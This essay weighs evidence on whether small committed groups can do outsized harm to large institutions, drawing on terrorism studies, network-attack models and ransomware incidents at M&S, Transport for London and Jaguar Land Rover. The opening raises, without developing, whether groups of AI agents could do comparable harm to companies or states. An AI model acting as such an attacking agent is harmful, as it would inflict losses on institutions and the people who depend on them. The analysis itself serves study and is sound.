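# Can small groups of committed agents do outsized harm to large institutions?

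## What counts as a small group, an institution and outsized harm

Small groups of determined people have long attacked, sabotaged and extorted far larger organisations. Nineteen hijackers carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, on the United States, a country of some 285 million people, and the costs far exceeded what the hijackers spent. Researchers disagree about whether such cases are typical. Some think a few committed people can do damage far out of proportion to their numbers. Others think such groups usually fail and people remember the exceptions. Still others think a small group achieves little by itself and matters mainly when it wins over larger numbers of people. More recently, people have asked whether a group of AI agents, meaning AI models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a computer, could do comparable harm to a company or a state.

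A fair amount of the disagreement comes down to what people count, so the definitions have to do some work here.

### Groups, institutions and harm

A committed group is one whose members keep pursuing a shared goal despite great personal sacrifice, such as going to prison, dying, or working unpaid for ten years. The definition applies whatever the goal is, and whether the members are fanatical or merely stubborn. There is no agreed cut-off for "small", and it probably makes more sense to judge a group's size relative to its target. Two hundred people is a very small group compared with an army, but not compared with a mid-sized firm.

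An institution is a large organisation with formal rules and many members, such as a state, an army or a company. Harm is outsized when the institution's loss is large relative to the attackers' numbers and spending.

"Harm" here means loss, whether or not the attackers' cause is just. Abolitionists who wrecked a slave trader's ships would have harmed his company in this sense, and so does a gang that locks a hospital out of its own records. Harm is "outsized" when the loss is large relative to the attackers' effort, whatever the victim's size. If six people cost a company $10 million, that is outsized harm even if the company takes in $4 billion a year and can easily absorb the loss. Outsized harm therefore doesn't require crippling an institution, which is much harder.

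### Damage done and aims achieved

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms distinguishes combat effectiveness, which is how much damage a group inflicts, from strategic effectiveness, which is how far it achieves its stated aims. He takes the distinction from Robert Pape's earlier work on bombing in war. A group can easily have one without the other. It can flatten a government building and leave the government less willing to negotiate, or win a concession with a threat that it never has to carry out. The two are effectively the same only for attackers who want destruction for its own sake.

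Abrahms considers only strategic effectiveness, and the 7 percent success rate he finds measures how often groups got what they wanted. A group can do outsized harm without achieving any of its aims, so this rate doesn't measure how much groups harmed their targets.

Abrahms also leaves out what he calls intermediate objectives, chiefly international attention and support, though he grants that terrorism often achieves them. One of his examples is the killing of eleven Israeli Olympians at Munich in 1972, after which the United Nations General Assembly invited the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat to address it. A group that gains recruits and a hearing at the UN but no territory has failed by Abrahms's measure, though it has done rather well if small groups have their effect by winning over larger ones.

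A group's aims are also hard to know. Abrahms compares groups' stated objectives with what governments went on to do. This method may count partial wins as failures, since groups may demand more than they would settle for. Abrahms, again drawing on Pape, answers that terrorists mostly want what many people in their own societies want, and differ in how much faith they put in violence. That seems fair for nationalist movements, but less convincing for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult on his list, whose objective he records as a utopian society in Japan.

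### Direct and induced harm

Direct harm is the loss an act itself causes, and induced harm is the loss caused by how the institution and others respond to it. If someone blows up a railway bridge, the destroyed bridge and stranded trains are direct harm, and five years of bag searches at every station are induced harm. The two can be hard to separate, as when a railway keeps a repaired line shut for an extra week out of caution, but the distinction is useful because an institution has some control over its own response and very little over the act itself.

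The size of the harm depends on which losses are counted. Suppose six people with a grievance against a port company spend $50,000 over a year and then burn down the building that controls the cranes at one of its terminals. Rebuilding costs $2 million. The terminal stands idle for nine days, which costs the company another $8 million. The company then closes its three undamaged terminals for inspection and hires guards for all four, at a cost of $30 million. The government orders every other port in the country to install new gates, which costs those ports $60 million in total.

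| What the count includes | Loss | Attackers' outlay | Loss per dollar of outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding only | $2 million | $50,000 | 40 |
| Rebuilding and the idle terminal (all the direct harm) | $10 million | $50,000 | 200 |
| Direct harm and the company's own response | $40 million | $50,000 | 800 |
| All of that and the other ports' gates | $100 million | $50,000 | 2,000 |
| The same loss, with the attackers' unpaid time priced at $300,000 | $100 million | $350,000 | 286 |
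| The same loss, with nine similar groups that police caught first | $100 million | $3.5 million | 29 |
| Rebuilding only, with unpaid time and the nine other groups | $2 million | $3.5 million | 0.6 |

Every row describes the same fire, yet a consultant who sells gates could quote 2,000 to 1 and a sceptic could reply that people who try such attacks lose money on them, and both would be telling the truth. Some entries are also debatable. The $60 million is not a loss to the port company, so it counts only if the institution under attack is the state or the whole port system. Part of the $8 million presumably went to rival ports that took the diverted ships, so that part is a loss to the company but hardly one to the country.

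### Why famous cases mislead

In real life, almost nobody would include those nine other groups, because almost nobody would have heard of them. Successful attacks get books and documentaries, while an attack that police stop early may get a paragraph in a local paper, and a plan that a group abandons gets nothing. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from a list of famous successes, because it leaves out the failures. Abrahms argues that earlier writing on terrorism had this problem because it relied on a few well-known victories. He instead studied every group on an official US government list, regardless of what had happened to it.

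Standard datasets on civil conflict leave out many rebel groups that fail early. For *How Insurgency Begins*, Janet Lewis tried to find every rebel group formed in Uganda since 1986, including those that collapsed within weeks, and found sixteen. Four became a viable threat to the government, and the other twelve failed to hold a base on Ugandan soil for more than a month or two. Of the two standard datasets she checked, one contains a single Ugandan group after 1986, the Lord's Resistance Army, and the other contains seven. Someone using the shorter list would conclude that every Ugandan rebel group became formidable, when only one in four did. The usual datasets include a conflict only once news media have reported at least twenty-five battle deaths in a calendar year, and most young rebel groups never reach that threshold. The same problem appears outside Uganda. Lewis also collected data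 on 83 armed groups across central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, and only 32 percent of them appear in the longer dataset, according to a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

Terrorism data have the same gap. The Global Terrorism Database, compiled by START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, holds more than 200,000 incidents. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it includes attempted attacks that failed but leaves out plots that ended before any attempt. Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson counted those plots too in START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), and found 121 jihadist plots against the country between 1993 and 2017. Fifteen, about 12 percent, succeeded completely, and another ten had some element of success. Outside intervention, usually by the police or the FBI, wholly or partly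 foiled 82 percent. Success here means only that the attackers carried out the physical act they had planned, regardless of how many people died or what came of it.

The missing plots are not a random sample either. People who plot alone, with no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with anyone they take for a fellow believer, made up 14 percent of the American plots. But 63 percent of the definite and possible cases of this kind had some success, and these made up nearly half of all plots that had any. A researcher who looked only at successful attacks would greatly overestimate how common such loners are among people who plan attacks. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, tested for this kind of problem in European jihadism and found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether they count plots or attacks.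 Adjusting for the capability of each state's security services did not solve the problem.

Scott Ashworth and three colleagues worked out just how little a list of this kind can reveal. Their target was a study in which Pape collected all 188 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2001 and found that 178 of them aimed to drive foreign troops out of the attackers' homeland. He took this as evidence that occupation breeds suicide terrorism. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008), in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, point out that the claim needs a comparison, which they call the attributable risk:

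$$AR = \Pr(\text{suicide} \mid \text{occupation}) - \Pr(\text{suicide} \mid \text{no occupation})$$

The attributable risk is the extra chance that an attack is a suicide attack when occupation is the motive. Computing it requires knowing the motives behind the period's other 3,967 terrorist attacks, which were not suicide attacks and aren't on Pape's list. If occupation motivated all of them, then 178 of 4,145 occupation-driven attacks used suicide, about 4 percent, compared with all ten of the attacks that had other motives. The attributable risk is then −0.957, meaning that occupation makes suicide tactics far less likely. If occupation motivated none of them, then all 178 occupation-driven attacks used suicide, compared with ten of the other 3,977, and the figure is close to +1. (The paper gives this upper limit as 0.944, but its own counts give 0.997. The difference doesn't affect the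 conclusion.) The measure can only run from −1 to 1, so the list rules out almost none of its possible values.

In *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), Pape denied that he had selected his cases by their outcome. Whoever is right about his wider argument, no one can calculate a rate from the 188 cases alone. Ashworth and colleagues add that even a complete record of terrorist attacks would not be enough, because it would still omit the groups with similar grievances that never turned to terror. Those groups are the hardest cases to find, and it isn't obvious how to list them.

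Counting foiled plots introduces an error in the opposite direction, because some of those plots might never have existed without the police. In a dozen of the American cases, the authorities knew of the plot from the first statement of intent and let it continue until the last moment, mostly with undercover officers supplying fake weapons. *American Jihadi Terrorism*, a comparison of killings with unsuccessful plots, notes that civil liberties groups have suggested that people who plan attacks alongside informants may be quite unlike real terrorists. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011), a study of 176 failed or thwarted plots against American targets, reports a similar complaint by organisations that track prosecutions, which say the government exaggerates how many plots it has stopped. Informants were the main reason for failure in 29 percent of the foiled plots in the START count, or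 about 28 plots. Excluding them all raises the share of complete successes from 12 percent to about 16, which is perhaps a smaller change than one might expect. The correction could be larger if informants were also involved in plots whose failure START attributes to surveillance.

Rates from different places are hard to compare for similar reasons. Ten European Union states reported 45 terrorist attacks for 2025, of which 22, almost half, were completed, 20 were foiled and three failed, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But the figures, from Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2026* (2026), cover every ideology and depend on what member states choose to report, whereas the American count follows jihadist plots from the first declaration of intent. The roughly fourfold gap in completion rates therefore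 does not show that European attackers are four times as competent.

### Hidden backers

A group may also look smaller than it is. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, many people took the attackers for a home-grown cell acting alone. According to Nesser's *Toward an Increasingly Heterogeneous Threat* (2014), it took nearly six years to establish a link to al-Qaeda, through a Moroccan handler named Amer Azizi. An estimate in 2005 of the harm done relative to the group's size would therefore have counted too few people. Later attackers in Europe had help that was even harder to see. *European Islamist Plots and Attacks Since 2014*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes the Islamic State group coaching recruits through attacks over encrypted messaging apps, which European officials called "remote control".

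Two thirds of the American plots involved a single person, yet only 14 percent count as truly solitary. Some of the difference surely reflects hidden support, but the definition of a solitary plotter also excludes anyone who met people he only assumed were fellow believers, such as undercover officers in a sting.

State sponsors distort the count most. Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement behind some of the best-known victories over stronger armies, has received money, weapons and training from Iran since its early days. In the port example, if a foreign government had secretly spent $5 million preparing the six arsonists, the ratio of 800 to 1 would drop to about 8 to 1. The harm would be the same, but the attack would look much more like ordinary conflict between states.

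A host population's contribution is harder to measure. Lewis argues that a new rebel group needs secrecy above all, whereas most writing on insurgency treats civilian support as food, money, shelter and recruits. Villagers usually learn roughly who the rebels are and where they were last seen, and if just a few of them tell the government, even a weak state can destroy the group. In her account, the groups that last tend to be those that form in ethnically homogeneous areas, where rumours in the rebels' favour travel along family ties and fewer people inform. So a band of thirty fighters may depend on several thousand people who do nothing except keep quiet. Whether to count these people as part of the group is partly a matter of taste, but thirty fighters would do less damage as strangers in a hostile district.

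A few people who want to extort a company can rent malicious software from one supplier, buy stolen passwords from another and pay a third to launder the proceeds. The suppliers don't share the group's goal or take on much of its risk, so it isn't useful to count them as members. But the attack still draws on their years of work, and the rental fee covers only a small fraction of that work because the supplier spreads the cost over many customers. With AI agents, it's unclear how many members a group even has, since one person can start a thousand copies of the same model.

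## The case that a few committed people can do damage far beyond their numbers

The case that a few people can do outsized damage rests more on two weaknesses of their targets than on the attackers' talent. A large organisation has to guard everything it owns all the time, while its attackers can choose where and when to strike. It also tends to run on a few shared systems and suppliers, so a failure in one place can stop work in hundreds of others. If that's right, size offers little protection and may even be a handicap, since a bigger organisation has more places to guard and more people relying on the same systems.

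### Attackers choose the time and place

In October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher and much of her government were staying. Five people died, but Thatcher survived. The IRA said afterwards that "we only have to be lucky once", while she would have to be lucky always.

Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose an organisation has 100 entry points, which could be doors, employees or computers, and each one holds against an attack with probability 0.99. If they hold or fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one fails is

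$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A defence that works 99 percent of the time at every point therefore fails more often than not.

But getting in is rarely the whole job. Suppose instead that an attack takes ten steps, that each goes unnoticed with probability 0.9, and that the defenders can stop the attack if they notice any one of them. The chance of success is then

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The attackers get past the defenders nine times out of ten at each step, but about two in three of their attacks still fail. Security specialists use the term "defender's dilemma" for the problem of guarding every entry point. Richard Bejtlich, who writes about detecting intrusions, has used "intruder's dilemma" for the problem of staying unnoticed at every step. The IRA also faced the intruder's dilemma. In 1991 it fired mortars at Downing Street while John Major's cabinet was meeting, and killed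 nobody.

Both results are sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 entry points, each holding with probability 0.99 | 63% |
| The same, each holding with probability 0.999 | 10% |
| 100 entry points that all hold or all fail together, with probability 0.99 of holding | 1% |
| Ten steps, each unnoticed with probability 0.9 | 35% |
| The same, each unnoticed with probability 0.8 | 11% |
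| One of 100 entry points (0.99) fails, and ten unnoticed steps (0.9) follow | 22% |
| Six steps, each unnoticed with probability 0.9 | 53% |
| Ten steps (0.9), with up to five independent attempts | 88% |

The entry-point calculation suits cases where any way in will do, attempts are cheap and a failed attempt costs nothing. Extortion over the internet fits rather well, because the attackers often don't mind which company they hit, so every poorly defended firm in the country is in effect one more entry point. Krebs (2026), in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, describes an American indictment of members of Scattered Spider, a loose English-speaking collective of hackers. Prosecutors allege 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, involving 47 American organisations, and at least $115 million in ransom payments. People who can make that many attempts don't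 need good odds on any one of them. (The indictment covers intrusions that prosecutors say took place, so it gives no idea how many attempts came to nothing.)

The ten-step calculation applies to a long plan against a specific target, where someone is watching and the plotters will be arrested if noticed. Most of the American jihadist plots in START's count were like this, and few succeeded.

The shakiest assumption in both calculations is that the events are independent. If all 100 doors have the same lock, they will mostly hold or fail together, and the chance of a break-in falls from 63 percent towards 1 percent. But a burglar who gets through one door can then get through all of them, so an organisation that standardises its defences may have fewer but worse break-ins. Dependence between the ten steps, by contrast, helps the attackers. If success depends only on whether anyone is checking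 the alarms that month, and there is a 90 percent chance that nobody is, the attack has a 90 percent chance of succeeding.

Commitment matters mostly through its effect on the ten-step calculation. A thief has to plan a getaway and hide the money. If four of the ten steps serve only to avoid capture afterwards, people who accept prison or death can skip them, and their chance of success rises from 35 to 53 percent. The suicide attackers whom Pape studied are the extreme case. Committed people may also try again after a failure that would make a thief choose another target, and five attempts at 35 percent give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. That figure assumes that the attackers stay free after each failure and that the defenders learn nothing from it. Both assumptions are doubtful once the police have noticed the group.

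### Hubs and shared suppliers

Getting in once matters much more if the place the attackers reach is one on which everything else depends. The best-known formal result here comes from the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They compared two kinds of network. In one, every node has roughly the same number of links. In the other, which they call scale-free, most nodes have only a few links and a small number of hubs have a great many. The share of nodes with $k$ links falls off as a power of $k$:

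$$P(k) \sim k^{-\gamma}$$

Airline routes are a familiar, if rough, example, with many small airports and a few like Atlanta.

The physicists simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, deleted some of the nodes, and measured how many links a message had to cross on average between those that remained. Deleting 5 percent of the nodes at random made almost no difference to the scale-free network, but deleting the 5 percent with the most links doubled the average distance. Nearly all the nodes in such a network are minor, so a random failure almost always hits an unimportant one, while an attacker who knows the map can target the hubs. The scale-free network broke into disconnected pieces once they had deleted about 18 percent of its nodes, starting with the best connected, whereas random deletions only wore it down gradually. A map of the internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after they removed about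 3 percent, again starting with the best connected.

Three percent of 6,209 is still about 186 hubs, and six people could hardly knock out that many well-run facilities at once. The result shows that targeted attacks are far more efficient than random failures, but not that a tiny group could carry one out. The map may also mislead. John Doyle and colleagues argued in 2005 that the internet's best-connected routers mostly sit near its edge, where they serve local customers, and that losing one would cut off those customers but leave the core working.

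The simulation also doesn't allow for people repairing and rerouting networks. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf electricity substation in California, which supplies Silicon Valley. Repairs took weeks and cost more than $15 million. That is outsized harm, but the operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. But the simulation also leaves out overload. When a hub fails, its traffic moves to its neighbours, which may then fail too.

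The result is more worrying for companies that share a supplier, because losing that one hub can disrupt many of them. Change Healthcare handles payments and claims between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024 criminals locked its systems. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the next month, and 94 percent reported financial damage. Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and put its own costs from the attack that year at about $3.1 billion, some 140 times the ransom. Shared suppliers can also fail without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance modeller Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. A malicious group with the same reach might have done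 worse, but it would first have faced the ten-step problem of getting that reach unnoticed.

### Marks and Spencer

In April 2025 intruders attacked the computer systems of the British retailers Marks and Spencer (M&S), the Co-op and Harrods. M&S stopped taking online orders for clothing and homeware for nearly seven weeks, according to Teiss' *UK authorities arrest four in major retail cyber attack probe*, and expected to lose up to £300 million in operating profit over the financial year. Its adjusted pre-tax profit for the half-year to September 2025 was £184 million, down from £413 million a year earlier. Insurers paid M&S £100 million towards its losses.

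Three months after the attacks, officers arrested four people aged 17 to 20 at their homes on suspicion of blackmail, money laundering and computer offences in connection with all three retailers, according to the National Crime Agency (2025), which handles serious crime in Britain. Prosecutors had charged none of them at that point, and Computer Weekly, a trade publication, cautioned that nobody could yet firmly attribute the attacks to Scattered Spider, the collective many people had linked to them. *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) cited unnamed sources who said that one of the four was Owen Flowers, a teenager from the West Midlands. The agency declined to confirm any names. An arrest does not establish guilt, so the claim that a handful of teenagers attacked M&S remains a suspicion, though a fairly well-supported one.

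In a different case, Flowers, by then 18, and Thalha Jubair, 20, each received five and a half years in prison in July 2026 after pleading guilty. They had broken into the systems of Transport for London, which runs the capital's public transport, in 2024. The National Crime Agency describes them as leading members of Scattered Spider and puts the loss and recovery costs at £29 million. The intrusion put 148 systems out of action, and all 27,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords. This is probably the best evidence in the British cases, because the attackers are named, they pleaded guilty, there is a loss figure, and both were teenagers at the time. Other people may have helped them, but even with twenty helpers the loss would be more than £1 million per attacker.

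The agency adds that a complete shutdown of London's transport network could have cost the economy up to £56 billion. That is more than 1,900 times the actual loss, and close to 2 percent of what Britain produces in a year. The agency didn't say how long the shutdown would last, and the trains kept running, so the figure is weak evidence of what these two could have achieved.

The intrusion lasted from 31 August to 3 September 2024, and police first arrested Flowers on 6 September, when they found him in the middle of hacking American healthcare companies. They could hardly have arrested him much faster, yet Transport for London still lost £29 million. Detection helps in the ten-step calculation only if it comes before the damage, and attackers who are reckless about being caught may need just a few days.

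Attackers also depend on a few central members, however. The National Crime Agency says that its action against Jubair and Flowers effectively halted Scattered Spider's criminal activity, and that Microsoft confirmed the arrests had materially weakened the group. If so, two young men accounted for a large share of what the agency calls the most significant cybercrime threat to Britain in recent years. That is strong evidence of how much a few people can do, but it is also reason to think that police can easily break up such a group once they know whom to arrest.

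### Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) did far more damage, and it's much less clear who was responsible. JLR shut down its own computers in response to the attack, which came at the end of August 2025. According to The Star's *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover* (2026), factories that normally made 5,000 vehicles a week stopped for five weeks, which implies that about 25,000 vehicles were delayed or never built. JLR employs 34,000 people and supports another 120,000 jobs at its suppliers.

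The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents by their economic cost, estimated that the JLR incident cost the country £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, said this appeared to be the most damaging cyber event ever to hit Britain, and rated it category 3 on a five-point scale. Its earlier estimate for M&S and the Co-op together was £270 million to £440 million, in category 2. The JLR figure comes from a model run before production was back to normal, and it depends on assumptions about how quickly the factories would recover. Still, most of it is lost output at JLR and its suppliers, which is much easier to estimate than, say, damage to reputation.

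JLR's own figures are smaller. The Star gives a loss of $350 million tied to the disruption in the financial year to March 2026, about a seventh of the centre's estimate. JLR's accounts for July to September 2025 list £196 million in exceptional costs from the incident. They also show a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, although American tariffs account for some of that fall. The difference between the company's figure and the national one is not the suppliers' share, because the centre counts JLR's lost output too. But the gap suggests that a company's own accounts can understate the total harm when thousands of other firms depend on it.

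Nobody has established who did it. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility at the time and posted screenshots from inside JLR's systems, and many people concluded that Western teenagers were responsible again. In June 2026 the *New York Times* reported, citing five people familiar with the investigation, that the attackers were Russian hackers whom Microsoft had already been tracking. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, the newspaper also reported that a Jordanian hacker had separately broken into part of JLR's network. The screenshots could therefore be genuine without showing who stopped the factories. JLR's security chief at the time told Muncaster that the attacker was "quite sophisticated" but didn't confirm any attribution.

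The evidence that the Russian state had a part in the attack is thin. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, told Muncaster that Russia was now highly suspected of having at least tacitly approved it. She pointed to the apparent lack of a ransom demand and to the timing, just before new vehicles were due to go on sale. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, would be surprised if state hackers were involved, since they are occupied with a war, and stresses that many arrangements lie between a state operation and ordinary crime. For example, a government might merely leave criminals alone so long as they cause trouble abroad. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said in July 2026 that a state had sponsored the attack, though he was not relying on an official defence ministry assessment. Pressorg24's *Россию подозревают в масштабной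 кибератаке на Jaguar Land Rover*, a Russian-language report of 25 October 2026 that relays his remarks from *The Telegraph*, adds that the British government had still not officially named anyone.

The £1.9 billion is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but there is no good estimate of how many attackers there were or what they spent. JLR is a very strong example if half a dozen criminals carried out the attack alone, but a much weaker one if they had a state's money and protection. It seems best to treat JLR as evidence of how much damage one intrusion can do to a hub, and to leave open how few people it took.

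Leiserson (2026) argues in *What's in a Norm?* that the British government's silence may encourage future attacks, and Uren thinks that attackers in Russia face no real downside anyway. People in that position can keep trying after they fail, so their situation is closer to the entry-point calculation than to the ten-step one.

None of these cases provides much evidence about commitment in the sense of accepting great personal sacrifice. Many ordinary criminals are also motivated by ransom, and Jubair and Flowers were living at home when police arrested them. The cases support the claim that few people are needed, but they don't show whether devotion would have added anything. Someone who holds the strongest form of the view would reply that this makes things worse. If people with no cause can do £29 million of damage, then people who are willing to go to prison for one, and who don't stop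 when a company offers to pay, could presumably do at least as much. That is plausible, but it's not obvious that devoted people would be as skilled at this as the criminals are.

### The objection that the firms survived

M&S and JLR are both still in business, which a sceptic could fairly call unsurprising. Large companies have reserves, insurers and lenders, and they can usually rebuild their systems within weeks. On this view, the attacks show that institutions are sturdy, and people mistake an expensive month for a threat to a company's survival.

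This seems right about collapse. Neither case suggests that a few hackers can destroy a large company, let alone a state, and £1.9 billion is well under 0.1 percent of Britain's annual output. But harm can be outsized without causing a collapse, and £300 million is far more than four people are likely to have spent.

JLR and M&S survived their attacks, but with difficulty. The government backed JLR with a £1.5 billion loan guarantee, which wasn't a loss in itself but did put public money at risk. A smaller firm could hardly have counted on that support. M&S was still answering questions about its recovery more than a year after the attack. Armstrong (2026), in *M&S to face shareholder grilling over cyber attack recovery*, reported that shareholders planned to press the company on whether it had recovered in any meaningful way.

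Looking only at large, well-known companies also misses the firms with the least protection. JLR's suppliers had orders cancelled or delayed, and many of them have far less access to credit than JLR. Some companies do go out of business. KNP Logistics, a British haulage group whose oldest business dated from 1865, went into administration in September 2023, three months after a ransomware attack, and about 730 people lost their jobs. The administrators also blamed difficult market conditions, so the firm may already have been in trouble when it was attacked.

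## The case that small groups usually fail

The sceptical case rests mostly on counts of terrorist and rebel groups, because researchers have listed these groups for decades and nobody keeps a comparable list of people who try to ruin a company. In nearly all of these counts, groups that attack states seldom get what they want, and most don't last long. It's less clear how much of this is due to small size, or whether groups that fail also do little harm.

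### Forty-two aims and three successes

Abrahms identified 42 policy aims among the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, and rated each aim on a four-step scale. A total success means the group got everything it asked for, as when Hezbollah drove foreign peacekeepers out of Lebanon. Lesser gains count as partial or limited successes. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka and for years held part of the island, count as a partial success, and Hamas, which wanted a state in all of historic Palestine, counts as a limited one. "No success" means no visible progress.

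Abrahms treats total and partial successes as successes, "no success" as failure, and limited success as neither. That leaves three successes in 42, or 7 percent. Adding the four limited successes raises the figure to 17 percent. He also chose scoring rules that favour the groups. He credits terrorism with every success, even where a peace process may have helped, and he doesn't count it as a failure when an attack provokes a damaging response. For comparison, he cites a 34 percent success rate for economic sanctions, which few people consider powerful.

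The groups did better when they wanted territory, succeeding in three cases out of eight. Abrahms reports that they failed in all 22 cases where they wanted to transform or destroy the target's society. (His table actually lists 25 such aims. The other three are ones that he scored as limited successes.)

He puts more weight on whom the groups attacked. In his table, 28 of the aims belong to groups that mostly attacked civilians, and none of those succeeded. The other 14, including all three successes, belong to groups that mostly attacked soldiers, police or diplomats. He explains this with a theory from social psychology called correspondent inference, which holds that people judge what someone wants by what their actions bring about. If a group kills shoppers, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, even if it has only asked for a strip of land. Governments then refuse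 to bargain because they don't believe any concession would satisfy the group.

This is plausible, but the numbers behind it are thin. The three successes came from just two groups, Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers, and nine of the 28 groups mostly attacked military targets. If success had nothing to do with targets, the chance that both successful groups would be among those nine is

$$\frac{9}{28} \times \frac{8}{27} \approx 0.095$$

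or about one in ten. Groups may also attack civilians because they are too weak to attack an army, in which case weakness could explain both the choice of target and the failure.

Another problem with the sample is that all 28 groups were still active after 2001, so it leaves out any that won earlier and stopped fighting, such as the National Liberation Front, which drove France out of Algeria and then governed the country. It also leaves out the many groups that collapsed early, and including them would lower the success rate. One of the three successes was undone in 2009, when the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers.

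### How 648 groups ended

A much larger study avoids some of these problems by including groups that had already won or collapsed. Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, used a database kept by RAND, an American research institute, to follow 648 terrorist groups that were active at some point between 1968 and 2006. By the end of that period 268 had ended, 136 had splintered and 244 were still going. RAND's brief on the study gives the main reason why each of the 268 ended:

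| Why the group ended | Share of the 268 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| It reached a political settlement | 43% | 115 |
| Police or intelligence agencies broke it up | 40% | 107 |
| It won | 10% | 27 |
| An army defeated it | 7% | 19 |

About 27 groups won, which is 10 percent of those that ended but only 4 percent of all 648. Both figures appear in arguments about terrorism, but using the lower one means counting every surviving group as a failure, which seems harsh. The higher one may also be too low, because most of the groups that settled had narrow aims, and groups with narrower aims were more likely to achieve them through a settlement. If even a quarter of the 115 groups that settled got a good part of what they wanted, the number of at least partly successful groups would roughly double.

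Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than 25 percent of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Some of the large groups may have grown because they were already winning, since people like to join the side that looks likely to win. Either way, most of the winners were no longer small when they won.

Police work ended nearly six times as many groups as armies did. This fits the ten-step calculation, in which a group fails as soon as someone notices it, and staying secret to avoid notice causes other problems. Many groups never become enough of a threat to require an army. A report in Africa Defense Forum, a magazine of US Africa Command, describes research that found about 70 percent of terror groups ended their campaigns within a year of their first attack. Lewis found much the same among Ugandan rebel groups.

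### Rebels who bomb civilians and rebels who don't

A low success rate doesn't prove that terrorism is a bad tactic. Overthrowing a government is hard, and groups that use other methods might do just as badly. Testing this requires comparing terrorist groups with similar groups that don't use terrorism, which neither Abrahms nor RAND did.

*Do Terrorists Win?* (Fortna 2015) compares rebels in civil wars who use terrorism with those who don't. Fortna counts rebels as using terrorism if they run a systematic campaign of indiscriminate violence against civilians in public places to influence a wider audience. In practice this mostly means bombing places like markets and buses. The definition excludes violence meant to punish informers, which nearly all rebels use, and massacres meant to drive people off their land. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda therefore doesn't count, despite its brutality.

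Fortna's 2013 draft lists 104 rebel groups that fought in civil wars between 1989 and 2004, and records how each war stood in 2009. She ranks the outcomes from 0 to 4 from the rebels' point of view. Ongoing war sits in the middle, because the rebels have gained nothing but have survived and can still hurt the state. A negotiated agreement ranks second from the top, since any concession changes a status quo that the government was fighting to keep. Counting up her list gives the following:

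| Score | Outcome by 2009 | Rebels who used terrorism (25) | Rebels who did not (79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government victory | 3 (12%) | 6 (8%) |
| 1 | Rebellion fizzles out | 7 (28%) | 11 (14%) |
| 2 | War still going on | 11 (44%) | 6 (8%) |
| 3 | Negotiated agreement | 4 (16%) | 40 (51%) |
| 4 | Rebel victory | 0 (0%) | 16 (20%) |

(Her text gives 24 groups that used terrorism, one fewer than her list.)

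Fortna finds surprisingly little evidence that terrorism only appears to fail because the rebels who choose it are weak and would have lost anyway. Among groups strong enough to fight a civil war, the weaker ones weren't significantly more likely to use terrorism. After she adjusts for factors including the rebels' strength and aims, whether the country was a democracy, and its population and income, wars with terrorism ended at a rate 59 percent lower than other wars, and a negotiated agreement was 80 percent less likely. In one of her models, government victory was also about four times as likely in wars with terrorism, but another model shows no clear difference, so that result is less certain.

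Her explanation is that terrorism helps rebels survive but not win. A few people can keep bombing after the government has destroyed most of their organisation. But bombing a market doesn't capture territory or weaken an army, and because it takes few resources, it may signal weakness. It also makes rebels seem unlikely to keep a promise and gives the government an excuse for harsh measures. Terrorism did less badly against democracies, which signed three of the four agreements in the table, but it brought no outright victories there either.

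The zero in the bottom row is out of date, because the Taliban, whom Fortna lists as using terrorism in a war still under way, took Kabul in August 2021. (She also counts them among the victors for taking Kabul in 1996, before they adopted terrorism.) Two more of the eleven unfinished cases have since produced peace agreements, with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines in 2014 and with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) in 2016. With those three changes, seven of the 25 groups that used terrorism (28 percent) have won or reached an agreement, compared with 71 percent of the others. The claim that terrorists never win is now wrong, but the gap remains large. The Taliban had tens of thousands of fighters, so their victory is weak evidence that a small group could win.

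### Evidence that attacks pay

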